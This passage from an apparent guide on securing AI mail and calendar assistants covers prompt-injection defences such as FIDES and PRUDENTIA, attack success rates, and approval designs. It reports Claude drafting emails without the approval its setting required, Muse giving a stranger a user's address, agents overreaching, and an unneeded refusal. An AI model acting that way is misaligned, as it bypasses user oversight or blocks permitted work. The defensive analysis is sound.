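The guarantee also has gaps, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies three. CaMeL trusts the user's initial request, which could include text pasted from elsewhere. An attacker can still distort the output, and information can leak through side channels such as timing. Garby and colleagues found a subtler flaw, which *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) confirms in its extension of the software. For example, a plan might set `urgent` to "no" and change it to "yes" only if the sender of a message asks for that. If the sender doesn't ask, `urgent` can keep its trusted tag, even though the sender determined its value.

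### Labelling data and tracking where it goes

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planner read a message when it must, but restricts what the assistant may do afterwards. It gives every piece of data two labels. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted. The confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data. When the assistant combines two items `x` and `y` into a new text `z`, the software computes the labels of `z`:

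```
z is trusted only if x and y are both trusted
readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)
```

The symbol ∩ means the people on both lists. Suppose the consultant, Anna, Ben, Chloe and Dev may read the Thursday event, while only the consultant and Anna may read the thread about the fee dispute. A text that draws on both may go to Anna but not to Ben, Chloe or Dev.

Before a tool call runs, the software checks it against two rules. Under the "trusted action" rule, a consequential action may run only if no untrusted text influenced the decision to take it. Under the "permitted flow" rule, a message may be sent if every recipient is already allowed to read its contents. A message must satisfy at least one of these rules. If the model opens the fee dispute and then tries to write to all four guests, the call fails both, whether it was caused by a hidden instruction or the model's own mistake.

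FIDES stores untrusted results in variables so that the planner doesn't lose its powers too early. The planner sees a variable's name and can pass it to a tool without seeing the text inside. It can also have a separate model answer a question about the text in a fixed format, such as a date, which leaves little room for a hidden instruction. If that isn't enough, the planner can open the variable, but everything it does from then on counts as untrusted.

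In the 2025 tests, FIDES stopped every AgentDojo attack. With the rules on, it completed on average 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1 model. When the researchers switched the rules off, the extra machinery reduced completed tasks by 6.3%.

PRUDENTIA, the successor that Kolluri and colleagues describe, enforces the same rules but also tells the planner about them. The planner can then choose a route that needs fewer approvals, and it must justify opening a variable before it does so. The researchers compared four agents on AgentDojo using o3-mini, a small OpenAI model from early 2025:

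| Agent | Tasks completed with no approval | Approvals needed across all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No labels, approval for every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Labels only | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% | About 17 |

They also ran PRUDENTIA on WASP, a benchmark with simulated GitLab and Reddit sites. Hidden instructions diverted the unprotected agents in 15–61% of cases, depending on the model and the site, but never diverted PRUDENTIA, which also needed no approvals. These tasks were easy to protect, though, because an agent can post a comment or upvote a post without reading what strangers wrote. A mail assistant spends much of its time on tasks that require reading strangers' messages.

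For those tasks, PRUDENTIA can ask the user to endorse a message, which relabels it as trusted. If a colleague emails a list of ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten approvals, but more depends on that one decision. If the consultant endorses a long email without noticing a line an attacker slipped into the quoted text, that line becomes trusted too.

The AgentDojo results also assume an ideal user, who approves every legitimate action and stops every harmful one. The guarantee covers only attacks through data. FIDES and PRUDENTIA assume the tools are trustworthy, so a malicious connector could defeat them, and neither prevents the model from misunderstanding an honest request. The completion rates were measured with old models and would probably be higher today. The security result should remain valid for longer, since it comes from rules in ordinary code.

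A harder problem is that nearly everything in a mailbox comes from outside. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, calls for principled ways to relax labels when it is safe. Without them, a developer has to choose between an assistant that keeps asking for approval and one that trusts the consultant's regular clients, along with anyone who takes over their accounts.

### Withdrawing powers after reading, and restricting recipients

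Labels also allow a simpler design without a second model. At the start of a task, the assistant may act unattended, because its context contains only the user's words and the developer's instructions. Once it reads an outside message, it needs the consultant's approval for every consequential action. A hidden instruction can then cause such an action only if the consultant approves it.

This is the "labels only" agent in the table. It needed a third fewer approvals than the agent without labels and completed just as many tasks. On WASP, the labels made almost no difference, because nearly every page contained text from strangers and the agent had to ask about every action. An inbox is more like those websites than like the average AgentDojo task. If the assistant starts work at 3 a.m. by reading new mail, it can no longer act without approval after the first message.

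Developers can recover some of that loss by changing the order in which the assistant works. In the Thursday request, the assistant can move the meeting before it searches the email thread. It can also handle each message in a fresh session, so that one hostile message doesn't restrict or influence the work on the other 119. Anything the assistant saves in its memory must then keep the labels, or the assistant could treat a hidden instruction as a trusted note the next day.

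Meta's Sentinel, which already vets what Muse does, could enforce such a rule. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Muse users can also limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time. A consultant could allow sending for a single task that involves no incoming mail, and let the permission expire before the assistant next reads the inbox.

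Restricting recipients takes less engineering. The connector accepts a message or invitation only if every address is on an approved list, so the assistant can't send client data to an unknown address through that tool. The consultant has to add each new client once, which is little work for someone who mostly writes to the same people. Kolluri and colleagues tested the stricter "permitted flow" version together with the other rules, so their figures don't isolate the effect of recipient limits.

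The list of approved recipients must come from a source that outsiders can't edit. An attacker who sends the consultant an invitation also chooses its guests, and anyone can copy extra people into an email thread. The connector should therefore accept guests from events the consultant created, or addresses from the consultant's own contacts. A simple list would still let through a message that an approved recipient shouldn't see. For example, Anna may attend the budget review but have no right to see what Ben wrote about her in confidence.

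### How often attacks succeed in 2026

The most detailed recent figures come from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. The benchmark grew out of the public prompt-injection competitions described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026). In September, Anthropic used a version with 37 scenarios for its Claude Fable 5.1 model. In each scenario, the attacker tries to cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or making an unintended payment. Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks that had worked well across different models.

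When Fable 5.1 ran without Anthropic's special safeguards against injection, attackers succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% of the time within 15. No attack succeeded in the tool-use scenarios, which come closest to a mail connector. When the model controlled a computer through its screen, attackers succeeded 4.1% of the time within 15 attempts. On these figures, a connector is a safer way to give the assistant access to the mailbox than a browser signed in to webmail. The choice of model matters even more. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 9.2% of the time against the best competing model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most others.

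In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks typed into the chat but 3.77% of those that arrived through tools and other outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

These percentages depend heavily on the attacks. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, gives a rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5. After Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report, the rate was 4.8%. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven browser agents on 1,024 tasks. Fixed attacks succeeded on 0.5–4% of the tasks. When attackers had up to 64 attempts and could build each one on the agent's earlier responses, they succeeded on 31% of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and 79–95% against the other five. The rate for Sonnet 5 was 8% when the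 attacker wanted the agent to change something rather than just give a false answer. An outsider who emails the consultant rarely sees how the assistant responded, so these rates are closer to a worst case than to a forecast.

The test most like the consultant's inbox contains no obvious injections. In *AgentPhishing*, Tan, Li and Zhao (2026) gave agents ordinary-looking work emails that asked for confidential information or a click on a link. Each agent chose an action, such as reporting, archiving or replying, and could draft a reply. Six agents safely handled every phishing email from older public collections. The researchers then had a model rewrite its instructions for composing such emails, using each agent's responses as feedback. On a scale where 1 means complete failure, the score of Qwen3.7-Plus rose from 0.12 to 0.95, while those of Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash changed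 much less. In an evaluation of nine agents, four recognised fewer than 10% of the phishing emails and complied with more than 45%. The agents had no real accounts, so "complied" means they chose the unsafe action or drafted an unsafe reply. In suggest-only mode, the consultant would still have to send such a draft.

Attacks can do harm even when they fail to take control of the assistant. In *INFUSE* (2026), attacks took control of Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 8.4% of runs, but the share of tasks it completed fell from 75% to 53%. A hostile message could therefore disrupt the morning summary without stealing anything.

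### Whether better models make these limits unnecessary

Some people at the leading companies think training is close to solving prompt injection. Willison (2026) quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who calls Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully". The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against it in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic found no successful attacks on Fable 5.1 in 110 browser environments with all safeguards on. If attacks almost never work, a defence that reduces completed tasks by up to 30% seems hard to justify.

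Much of this is right for a consultant who uses one of the most resistant models. A classic injection is now unlikely on any given day, and few people would accept an assistant that fails at nearly a third more of its tasks to prevent it. But a test that finds no vulnerabilities can miss a small risk. If 2% of comparable scenarios were vulnerable, a sample of 129 would contain none about 7% of the time. Small rates also matter because attackers can send many emails for almost nothing. At Fable 5.1's rate of 0.1%, an attacker who reached 100,000 similar assistants with one message each could expect about 100 successes.

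The user may not always get the model that did well in the test, either. When Fable 5.1's safety filters flag a request, Anthropic's software passes it to an older model. In a coding test with a stronger attacker, 57% of attempts succeeded, and every successful attempt was against the older model. In the tool-use scenarios, under 10% of requests were passed to the older model, so the effect on email should be smaller. Still, a user who relies on the model alone to resist hidden instructions has to know which model is answering.

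Anthropic doesn't rely on training alone because, as it wrote in an engineering post in May, protection in the model "will never be 100% effective." The phishing and near-task results support that view, because those attacks use requests that look like normal work, and a more obedient model isn't necessarily better at refusing them.

The consultant should keep the limits that take little effort. Withholding the scope for sending adds a few clicks to each reply. An approved list of guests and recipients takes even less effort, and the consultant should set one up before giving the assistant permission to edit the calendar. Full data tracking makes more sense for a company whose assistant reads strangers' mail and sends replies overnight unsupervised.

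## Decide which actions need approval and what enforces the rule

Scopes and recipient lists rule out some mistakes, but an assistant can still do damage with the permissions it keeps. With `Mail.ReadWrite`, it can file a newsletter or delete a signed contract, and Microsoft allows both. For each action that remains possible, the consultant has to decide whether the assistant may take it freely, must ask first or may never take it, and needs a control that enforces the decision.

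### Sort actions by what a mistake would cost

In most cases, whether an action needs approval depends on whether the consultant can undo it, whether it reaches other people, and how sensitive the data is that it uses or passes on. OpenAI applies similar tests in ChatGPT, where an action may need extra review if it can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be difficult to undo.

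The consultant can turn the answers into a decision by taking the first line that fits:

```
never   if the action gives someone lasting access to mail or calendars,
        or destroys the means of undoing other actions
ask     if another person will notice it, if the user cannot fully undo it,
        or if it passes sensitive data to someone new
allow   otherwise
```

For twelve common actions, this gives:

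| Action | Can the consultant undo it? | Whom does it reach? | Data at stake | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and read mail for a task | Nothing to undo | Nobody new | Possibly very sensitive | Allow |
| Label or archive a message | Yes | Nobody | Little | Allow |
| Save a draft | Yes | Nobody until someone sends it | Whatever the draft quotes | Allow |
| Move a message to the bin | Yes, until the provider clears the bin | Nobody | One message | Allow, but ask about batches |
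| Empty the bin | No | Nobody | Everything deleted recently | **Never** |
| Send or forward a message | No | Every recipient | Text and attachments | Ask |
| Unsubscribe from a mailing list | Usually, by signing up again | The sender | Confirmation that the address is in use | Ask |
| Create a forwarding rule | The rule yes, the copies no | Whoever receives the copies | All matching future mail | **Never** |
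| Block out time with no guests | Yes | Nobody, or colleagues who see "busy" | Little | Allow |
| Accept an invitation | Partly | The organiser | The consultant's availability | Ask |
| Move or cancel a meeting with guests | Partly | Every guest | The event's details | Ask |
| Share a calendar | The sharing yes, what people saw no | Whoever gets access | Every event on it | **Never** |

Deleting a forwarding rule is quick but doesn't recall the emails it has already forwarded, which may include password-reset links. The rule also keeps running after the consultant disconnects the assistant. A consultant who needs such a rule can set it up by hand.

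Emptying the bin makes earlier deletions permanent, even though it looks like housekeeping. If the assistant bins the wrong thread on Monday and empties the bin on Tuesday, the consultant can no longer restore the thread.

Accepting an invitation can cause problems even if the consultant declines later, because the organiser may already have booked a room or turned down somebody else. Strangers can send invitations too, so an assistant that accepts them freely would let anyone fill the calendar. Meta advises people who build on its Muse Wonder models to have a person confirm irreversible actions, according to Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026). That is good advice, but a developer who applied only that test might let the assistant accept invitations without approval, because an acceptance can be withdrawn.

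Reading is set to "allow" despite the sensitive data, because asking for approval before reading each of 120 messages would make a morning summary pointless. The choice of scopes and account therefore has to limit what the assistant can read.

The number of actions also matters. One wrongly binned message is a nuisance, but 3,000 could take the consultant a day to sort out. The connector can count calls and start requiring approval after, say, the twentieth deletion in an hour.

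Some products sort actions more crudely. Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals* describes how the company's assistant, Work, divides connector functions into read-only tools and interactive ones, which create, change, send or delete something. By default, Work asks before every interactive call. The division is easy to understand, but it groups labelling a newsletter with writing to a client. All 40 of the consultant's daily actions change something, so Work would ask 40 times a day until the consultant pre-authorised some functions. Under the sorting above, only the 15 replies and acceptances need a decision.

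### Approval of each action, standing rules and automated review

When each action needs approval, the gate should run exactly the call that the consultant saw and approved. Otherwise, the model could change a message's recipients afterwards and send it to people the consultant hadn't approved. If the consultant doesn't answer, the message stays unsent.

This design takes up a lot of the user's attention. Fifteen requests a day come to 3,750 in a working year, and people who see many requests tend to approve them without much thought. Axios reports that Meta's executives had this in mind when they designed Muse, so it lets lower-risk tasks proceed once the user has authorised them.

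A standing rule needs no attention when a call is made and always treats the same call the same way. But people tend to write broader rules than the job needs. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had written a rule letting some shell commands run without asking first, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Anthropic counts 5% who allowed every command and another 43% whose rules were nearly as broad, for example because they allowed any Python program. Those users are programmers, who should understand the consequences better than most people who connect an assistant to their mailbox.

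Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes automated review, in which a classifier checks each tool call for destructive actions, such as mass deletion, before it runs. A similar classifier for email could detect that a reply agrees to a fee, which a rule about "sending messages" cannot do. But the consultant can't predict when the classifier will make a mistake.

A developer can combine all three, and the order matters. In Claude Code's auto mode, permission rules apply before the classifier, except for very broad rules that allow things. For a mail assistant, a cautious order would be:

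```
never   if any rule forbids the call
ask     if a rule requires approval, if the reviewer flags the call,
        or if no rule covers it
allow   if a rule allows the call and the reviewer does not flag it
```

In this arrangement the reviewer can add a question but never remove one. Suppose that 1% of the 3,750 replies and acceptances are wrong and that the reviewer catches 80% of those. If the reviewer replaces the consultant, seven or eight mistakes a year go out that no one has seen. If the reviewer only adds questions, the consultant still sees all 3,750, and the reviewer's errors can't let a bad message through. Automated review then saves the consultant no work, but it makes the "allow" group safer, so the consultant can put more actions into it.

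The line "or if no rule covers it" is for new tools. If a connector's maker adds a function that changes mailbox settings, an old rule about the mailbox in general shouldn't give the assistant permission to use it.

### A seller who chose "Always"

In late September 2026, the content creator Matt Robb let Muse sell a computer keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that within a day, Muse accepted a buyer's offer, arranged a pickup and gave out Robb's home address. When the buyer arrived late in the evening, Muse wrote "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. Robb was not available and knew nothing about the deal.

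The only public record is Robb's own account and screenshots, which don't show why Muse released the address, according to Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace*. Mint reports that Robb later realised he had chosen "Always" when Muse requested permission. He had thought Muse would still check with him about offers. Meta replied that Muse had not breached its privacy controls and that the company would make the permission prompt clearer.

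Meta's reply may well be accurate, since Muse seems to have stayed within the permission as the software recorded it. But that permission covered a type of action, and the danger came from the content of particular messages. Anyone could delegate the one-word answer to "Is it still available?" A message with a home address reaches a stranger, contains sensitive data and can't be undone, so it belongs in the "ask" group on all three counts.

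Robb needed Muse either to ask before sending each message or to follow a narrower rule, under which it could answer questions about the keyboard but had to ask before agreeing to a price, a time or a place. Limiting the permission to one task or a set period would not have helped, because the whole sale was one task and the trouble took less than a day. Software can enforce part of the narrower rule without a model's judgement, for example by holding any message that contains the user's street address. Recognising an agreement on price requires a model to review the messages, and it may miss some agreements.

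The word "always" also means different things in different products. In Muse, "Always allow" covers that type of action for that connector from then on. In ChatGPT, it covers supported future actions on the connected account. In the approval prompt in Mistral's Work, it covers one function and lasts only for the session. A user who switches products could easily allow much more than they meant to. A clearer button would state what the user is allowing, such as "Send any message to any buyer without asking, until I change this".

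### Where a rule can take effect

After the failed pickup, Robb wrote to Muse, "Don't agree for pickup unless you check with me." Muse apologised, according to TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’*. The model receives an instruction like this as text. Unless the software also changes the stored permission, the same control would let the next pickup arrangement through.

The consultant's rules can take effect in four places:

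| Place | What happens to a forbidden call | What the rule can depend on | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The model usually doesn't write it | Anything the user can put into words | The model forgets, misreads or overrides the rule |
| The assistant's application | The maker's code holds or drops it | The tool and account, sometimes the content | A bug, a changed setting or another route such as a browser |
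| Proxy | A separate program refuses to forward it | The tool, recipients, calendar or number of calls | Any route that bypasses the proxy |
| Provider | Google or Microsoft refuses it | The scope and the account | A scope that covers more than its name suggests |

A proxy, such as MiniScope, sits between the assistant and the provider and keeps the real access token.

A rule in the prompt differs from the others because the connector never sees it and passes on any valid call that the token covers. The protection therefore depends on how rarely the model writes a forbidden one. If the model breaks the rule with probability *p* at each opportunity, the chance of at least one breach in *n* opportunities is:

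```
1 − (1 − p)^n
```

Over the year's 3,750 replies and acceptances, a model that follows the rule 99.9% of the time has a 98% chance of breaking it at least once. At 99.99%, the chance is still 31%. The formula assumes that failures are independent, but real failures cluster. A model may follow a rule perfectly for months, then break it 50 times in an afternoon after losing the instruction during a long session, as happened to Summer Yue.

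Microsoft makes the same point about prompts and adds that any control inside the environment that an agent can inspect or change is "just one tool call away from being bypassed". If an assistant can edit files on the consultant's laptop, a file of approval rules stored there offers little more protection than the prompt. Even without hostile intent, the assistant might change the file because a rule is blocking a task the consultant asked for.

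Prompts are still useful for preferences that code can't check, such as a friendly tone or morning meetings. They can also reduce the number of bad calls that reach the real controls.

Rules in the assistant's application take little effort to set up, but they cover only the routes the application controls. When Michael and Roesner tested ChatGPT's agent mode, which works through a remote browser, they found no way to set permissions for it. Agent mode opened Gmail without asking, although ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode needed approval to do so.

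Muse's Sentinel covers more routes, including the browser. It can allow an action, block it or refer it to the user. According to SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its 'secure by design' personal AI agent Muse* (2026), Sentinel looks for an existing policy that authorises the action and asks the user if it finds none. Tarek Sheasha, a vice president at Meta, says the agent "can't override" Sentinel. Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026) says Sentinel also checks the information Muse sends out.

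This is a sound place for a control, because a hidden instruction that takes over Muse would still have to get past a separate process. But the control enforces whatever permission the user has granted. If Robb's "Always" counted as a policy for messages to buyers, Sentinel would have had no basis for blocking them. Keeping the control separate from the model protects against an assistant that breaks the rules, but Robb's problem was the rule itself.

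Each of the consultant's rules should be enforced by the strictest control that can express it. For a Google account, the provider can enforce all three "never" decisions, because `gmail.modify` doesn't permit permanent deletion or changes to forwarding, and `calendar.events.owned` doesn't permit calendar sharing. On Microsoft 365, `Mail.ReadWrite` permits deletion, so the connector or a proxy has to leave out the deletion tool. ChatGPT's standard Outlook connection includes permission to change mailbox settings, which allows forwarding rules, so a consultant who uses it would depend on OpenAI's software to prevent them.

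The provider can't enforce the "ask" decisions, because an OAuth scope has no option to require approval before each action. These decisions need a gate in the application or a proxy. With a proxy, the consultant or their company controls the rules and can keep them when switching assistants. The proxy should refuse calls when it fails or gets no answer, because otherwise a crash could leave the account unprotected. For most individuals a proxy is too much work, and they will have to rely on the gate in the product.

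### What Michael and Roesner found

Michael and Roesner, from the University of Washington, made the most careful comparison of these designs. They reviewed 21 proposed systems from 2024 to 2026 that let individual users, not just the maker, set an agent's permissions. For each system they recorded how the user states a rule, how the software turns the rule into a policy it can apply, and what enforces the policy.

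Each of the researchers' three aims is common on its own, but no system fully met all three. Twelve systems reduce the user's effort, mostly by accepting rules in ordinary language or predicting them from the task. Eleven define their rules formally, and twelve enforce them without a model. Of the twelve that reduce effort, five also enforce rules without a model and two others define them formally.

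The consultant's mail illustrates the conflict. "Don't send anything sensitive to people who shouldn't have it" takes five seconds to write, but software needs a model to interpret it, and the model may get it wrong. For code to check a rule exactly, somebody has to write one that names tools, addresses and calendars. Michael and Roesner think a system could meet all three aims, because existing systems already meet different pairs of them. They consider AC4A and PRUDENTIA, the Microsoft system that tracks data labels, the closest, but AC4A lacks a worked-out formal basis for its rules and PRUDENTIA asks the user too often.

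Only six of the 21 systems clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and two of those allow it only between sessions. Users need this option because, as Robb's case shows, people discover what a permission means by watching what the assistant does with it. Several systems come with formal rules, but none has a proof that the program enforcing them is correct.

In late May and early June 2026, Michael and Roesner also tested five commercial products: Claude, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat mode, ChatGPT's agent mode and Codex. They connected the chatbots to a Gmail account made for the experiment, asked them to do tasks such as drafting and sending an email, and repeated the request in a new session under each permission setting.

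Claude offered three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, Claude sometimes created an email draft without asking. The browser's log showed that the software had marked the call as requiring no approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from their prompt. They reproduced the behavior at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on July 2.

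A draft is a mild case because nobody else sees it, and the consultant would allow it anyway under the sorting above. Michael and Roesner don't report that Claude sent a message without approval. The result is still a serious criticism of the setting, because a user who chose "Needs approval" couldn't know that a model could skip asking, or for which actions. The user also couldn't prevent this except by blocking the tool. Claude's explanation is weak evidence about the cause, since models often describe their own behaviour inaccurately, but the log entry doesn't depend on that explanation.

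ChatGPT's chat mode, by contrast, asked before every action covered by a permission, and the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance. When a model intervened, it only added refusals. Asked to send an email worded like a typical prompt injection, ChatGPT declined and cited OpenAI's safety checks. An unnecessary refusal like this is annoying, but the user knows it happened, whereas the user learned that Claude's question had been waived only by noticing the draft.

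Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, left automated review off until the user switched it on. That is more transparent, but the switch applied to every tool in the session, so a consultant with a similar control couldn't use automated review for labels and still approve each message personally.

### How the settings have changed since

These tests cover the products as of early summer, and both companies have since changed their approval settings. By September, OpenAI had documented four permission levels in ChatGPT. Under "Always ask", ChatGPT requests approval before reading data or making changes. Under "Allow read actions", it asks only before making changes. "Allow low-risk actions" lets it make some changes without asking, and "Allow all actions" lets it make all changes without asking. The standard account-wide menu doesn't offer the last level, but it may be available for an individual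 app or account.

ChatGPT users can now avoid the constant questions that Michael and Roesner criticised, but OpenAI's software decides which actions count as low-risk. OpenAI lists sending an invitation and editing a record among the actions that may need more review, but it doesn't promise that the software will ask about each of them. The software may also deny a sensitive action without asking. Users can set a different level for each connected account. Members of a company workspace don't get "Always allow" as a lasting permission for these app actions.

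In late October, Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* stated that each action Claude took required the user's explicit approval by default. By late November, Anthropic had added an exception for a new Auto mode. In that mode, Claude can send, reply to and forward email without the user's approval, unless an automated check flags the action or the user's organisation requires approval. Anthropic warns that the check "can miss risky actions". Users who want to approve actions themselves can choose Manual mode or, where available, set a tool to "Always ask".

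Auto mode is an improvement in one respect, because Anthropic now tells users that a model may approve actions. The help page doesn't mention the draft that Claude created under "Needs approval", so it's unclear whether this can still happen outside Auto mode. Users can test this before activation by selecting the strictest setting and asking for a draft.

Outside Auto mode, Claude still asks for approval by default before sending from Gmail. TechRadar's *'I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply'* reported that when Anthropic launched the feature, some users objected to the idea of Claude writing to clients without the user seeing the message first. The permission users grant on Google's consent screen already covers sending, so only Anthropic's software prevents Claude from sending a message without approval.

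The default mode also depends on where someone uses Claude. According to Anthropic, Auto is the default in the side panel for Cowork. A consultant who has set the Gmail connector to require approval could open the side panel next to their webmail and work under a different rule. In a third mode, Skip, Claude acts without asking for approval and without an automated check.

Muse has separate settings for connected apps and for its web browser, according to Starry Hope's *Meta Muse on Omarchy Linux as a Web App* (2026), which describes a hands-on trial in October. Both default to "Ask for some actions", which for apps means that Muse asks before sharing the user's information or making important changes. Under the stricter setting, "Always ask", it asks before any action. Purchases need approval every time, but for other tasks Meta lets users decide whether Muse must ask at each step. Asking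 before each email therefore appears to be a default that users can waive, as Robb did for his messages to buyers.

| | Strictest setting | Middle setting | What decides in the middle setting | Loosest setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Always ask, including before reading | Allow low-risk actions | OpenAI's assessment of risk | Allow all actions, for some apps and accounts |
| Claude | Manual, or "Always ask" for a tool | Auto | An automated check | Skip, in the browser extension and desktop app |
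| Muse | Always ask, for apps and for the web | Ask for some actions (default) | Sentinel, using the user's permissions | Always allow, for a type of action in one app |

Users should also check how much each approval covers. In Starry Hope's trial, Muse asked to use the web for a research question, "starting with" one named site, and a single "Allow" covered every site it visited for that task. When the tester denied another request, Muse offered to try another approach. Starry Hope warns that a denial stops one request but doesn't permanently block the site, so the consultant should read the new proposal as carefully as the one they refused.

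In ChatGPT, the consultant could choose "Allow read actions" and leave archiving to ordinary Gmail filters, which avoids 25 of the daily questions. In Claude, they could stay in Manual mode, allow the labelling tool and still require approval for sending email and changing the calendar. In Muse, "Always ask" is the better starting point, with "Allow for this task" for work that stays inside the mailbox and "Allow once" for anything another person will receive. These settings are worth rechecking after each major update, because within about a month Anthropic added a mode that can send email without asking.

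## Design approval requests that people will judge correctly

After the consultant has sorted the assistant's 40 daily actions, 15 replies and acceptances still need approval. How much the approval gate helps depends on how well the consultant judges them. The best evidence so far suggests that people approve many actions they never asked for, even when the approval request describes the action plainly.

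### How much overreach people let through

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. The assistant was supposed to sort out an inbox and calendar, get the user to the airport and finish the trip plans. Eleven actions served those goals, such as booking a $35 airport ride. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading recent bank transactions and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

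Each participant used one of three designs. Some approved or denied every action. Others had automated review, in which a model let eight actions run and referred ten to the user. The rest first set standing rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information. For this group, five actions outside these categories ran automatically.

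| | Approval of each action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions and rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjusting for the actions and their order, Yan estimates that standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The 14.5-point gap with automated review was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants completed most of the required actions under all three designs.

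The reviewing model referred all seven overreach actions to the user, but people approved them 46% of the time. Standing rules also left most decisions to people, because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran under standing rules, a person had approved 133, and "allow" rules had permitted the other 15. The "never" rules blocked 31 overreach actions but also blocked 11 required ones.

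Overreach isn't always harmful. Nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, and many may have found it helpful. Excluding that call, approval rates were 32% for people who judged every action, 40% under automated review and 61% under standing rules. Some of the other approvals are harder to explain that way. Of the 23 rule-writers who got a request to read their private messages, 17 agreed.

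Yan also asked participants about such actions beforehand. In 56 cases, a rule-writer had said "never" to a kind of overreach and later got a request for it. Rule-writers approved 24 of these requests. They may have changed their minds on seeing the particular case, but Yan didn't collect their reasons.

It's also unclear why people who wrote rules approved requests more often. They weren't asked about actions they had already banned, which raises their approval rate but can't explain why more overreaching actions went ahead overall. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel protected. Participants reported feeling in control under all three designs, so a user's sense of control is a poor guide to how much overreach they stop.

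The study has serious limits. It was a single-author, scripted simulation that lasted about 11 minutes and used no live accounts or real money. After the initial random assignment, Yan recruited more people for the standing-rules group only. Excluding these later recruits widened the gap to 25 points but left just 16 rule-writers. The four categories were coarse, and narrower rules might have led fewer people to choose "ask". The ranking of the designs is therefore less certain than the finding that people let a lot of overreach through under every design.

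### What this means for 40 actions a day

If 2 of the consultant's 40 daily actions are overreach, the assistant attempts 500 such actions in a working year. At the rates in Yan's study, the three designs would give:

| Design | Requests per day | Overreach that runs per day | Overreach that runs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | 40 | 0.8 | About 200 |
| Automated review | About 12 | 0.9 | About 230 |
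| Standing rules | About 20 | 1.2 | About 300 |

Without an approval step, all 500 would run, so even the weakest design prevents about 200. But none of the designs is reliable enough for an action that would be disastrous even once. The consultant should make such actions impossible by withholding the scope or removing the tool.

The figures could be worse in practice. In the study, 7 of 18 actions were overreach, while a consultant who approves every action would see overreach in one of every 20 requests and could easily get used to clicking "Allow". On the other hand, the consultant knows the clients and has more at stake than a participant in a simulation.

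Participants who judged every action spent about eight seconds on each. At an ordinary reading speed, that is enough time to read about 30 words, such as "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass", but not a reply to a client. If the consultant's 15 daily requests were all 100-word replies, reading them would take about six minutes, so someone who finishes in two minutes hasn't read them in full.

### How attention wears off

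Yan's session was too short to show what happens after months of requests. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied people who had been using coding agents for longer. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

In the survey, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Another complained that having to click every ten seconds defeats the point of working faster.

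About 77% of the practitioners said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. This is a sensible way to divide attention, but it works only if the request makes the risk visible. For example, a request labelled "Update event" looks routine even when the update will notify every guest.

The volunteers described their own behaviour and may have overstated how careful they are. Their habits also come from programming, and 59% said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information.

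Salerno and colleagues also cite a report that users of Claude Code approve 93% of its requests. A high approval rate alone doesn't prove rubber-stamping, though people often treat it as proof. If 38 of the consultant's 40 daily actions are legitimate, a perfect judge would approve 95% of them. The important test is whether the denials include the two wrong actions.

### What a request should show

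Suppose the consultant has asked the assistant to "move Thursday's meeting and tell everyone", and the assistant has written an email to the whole thread. A poor request would ask "Allow the assistant to use Gmail?" A better one would look like this:

```
SEND ONE EMAIL from your work account

To            11 people: Anna, Ben, Chloe, Dev
              and 7 who are NOT on the invitation   [show addresses]
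Text          "Thursday's budget review has moved to Friday at 10:00."
Quoted below  4 earlier messages                    [show full text]
Attachments   None
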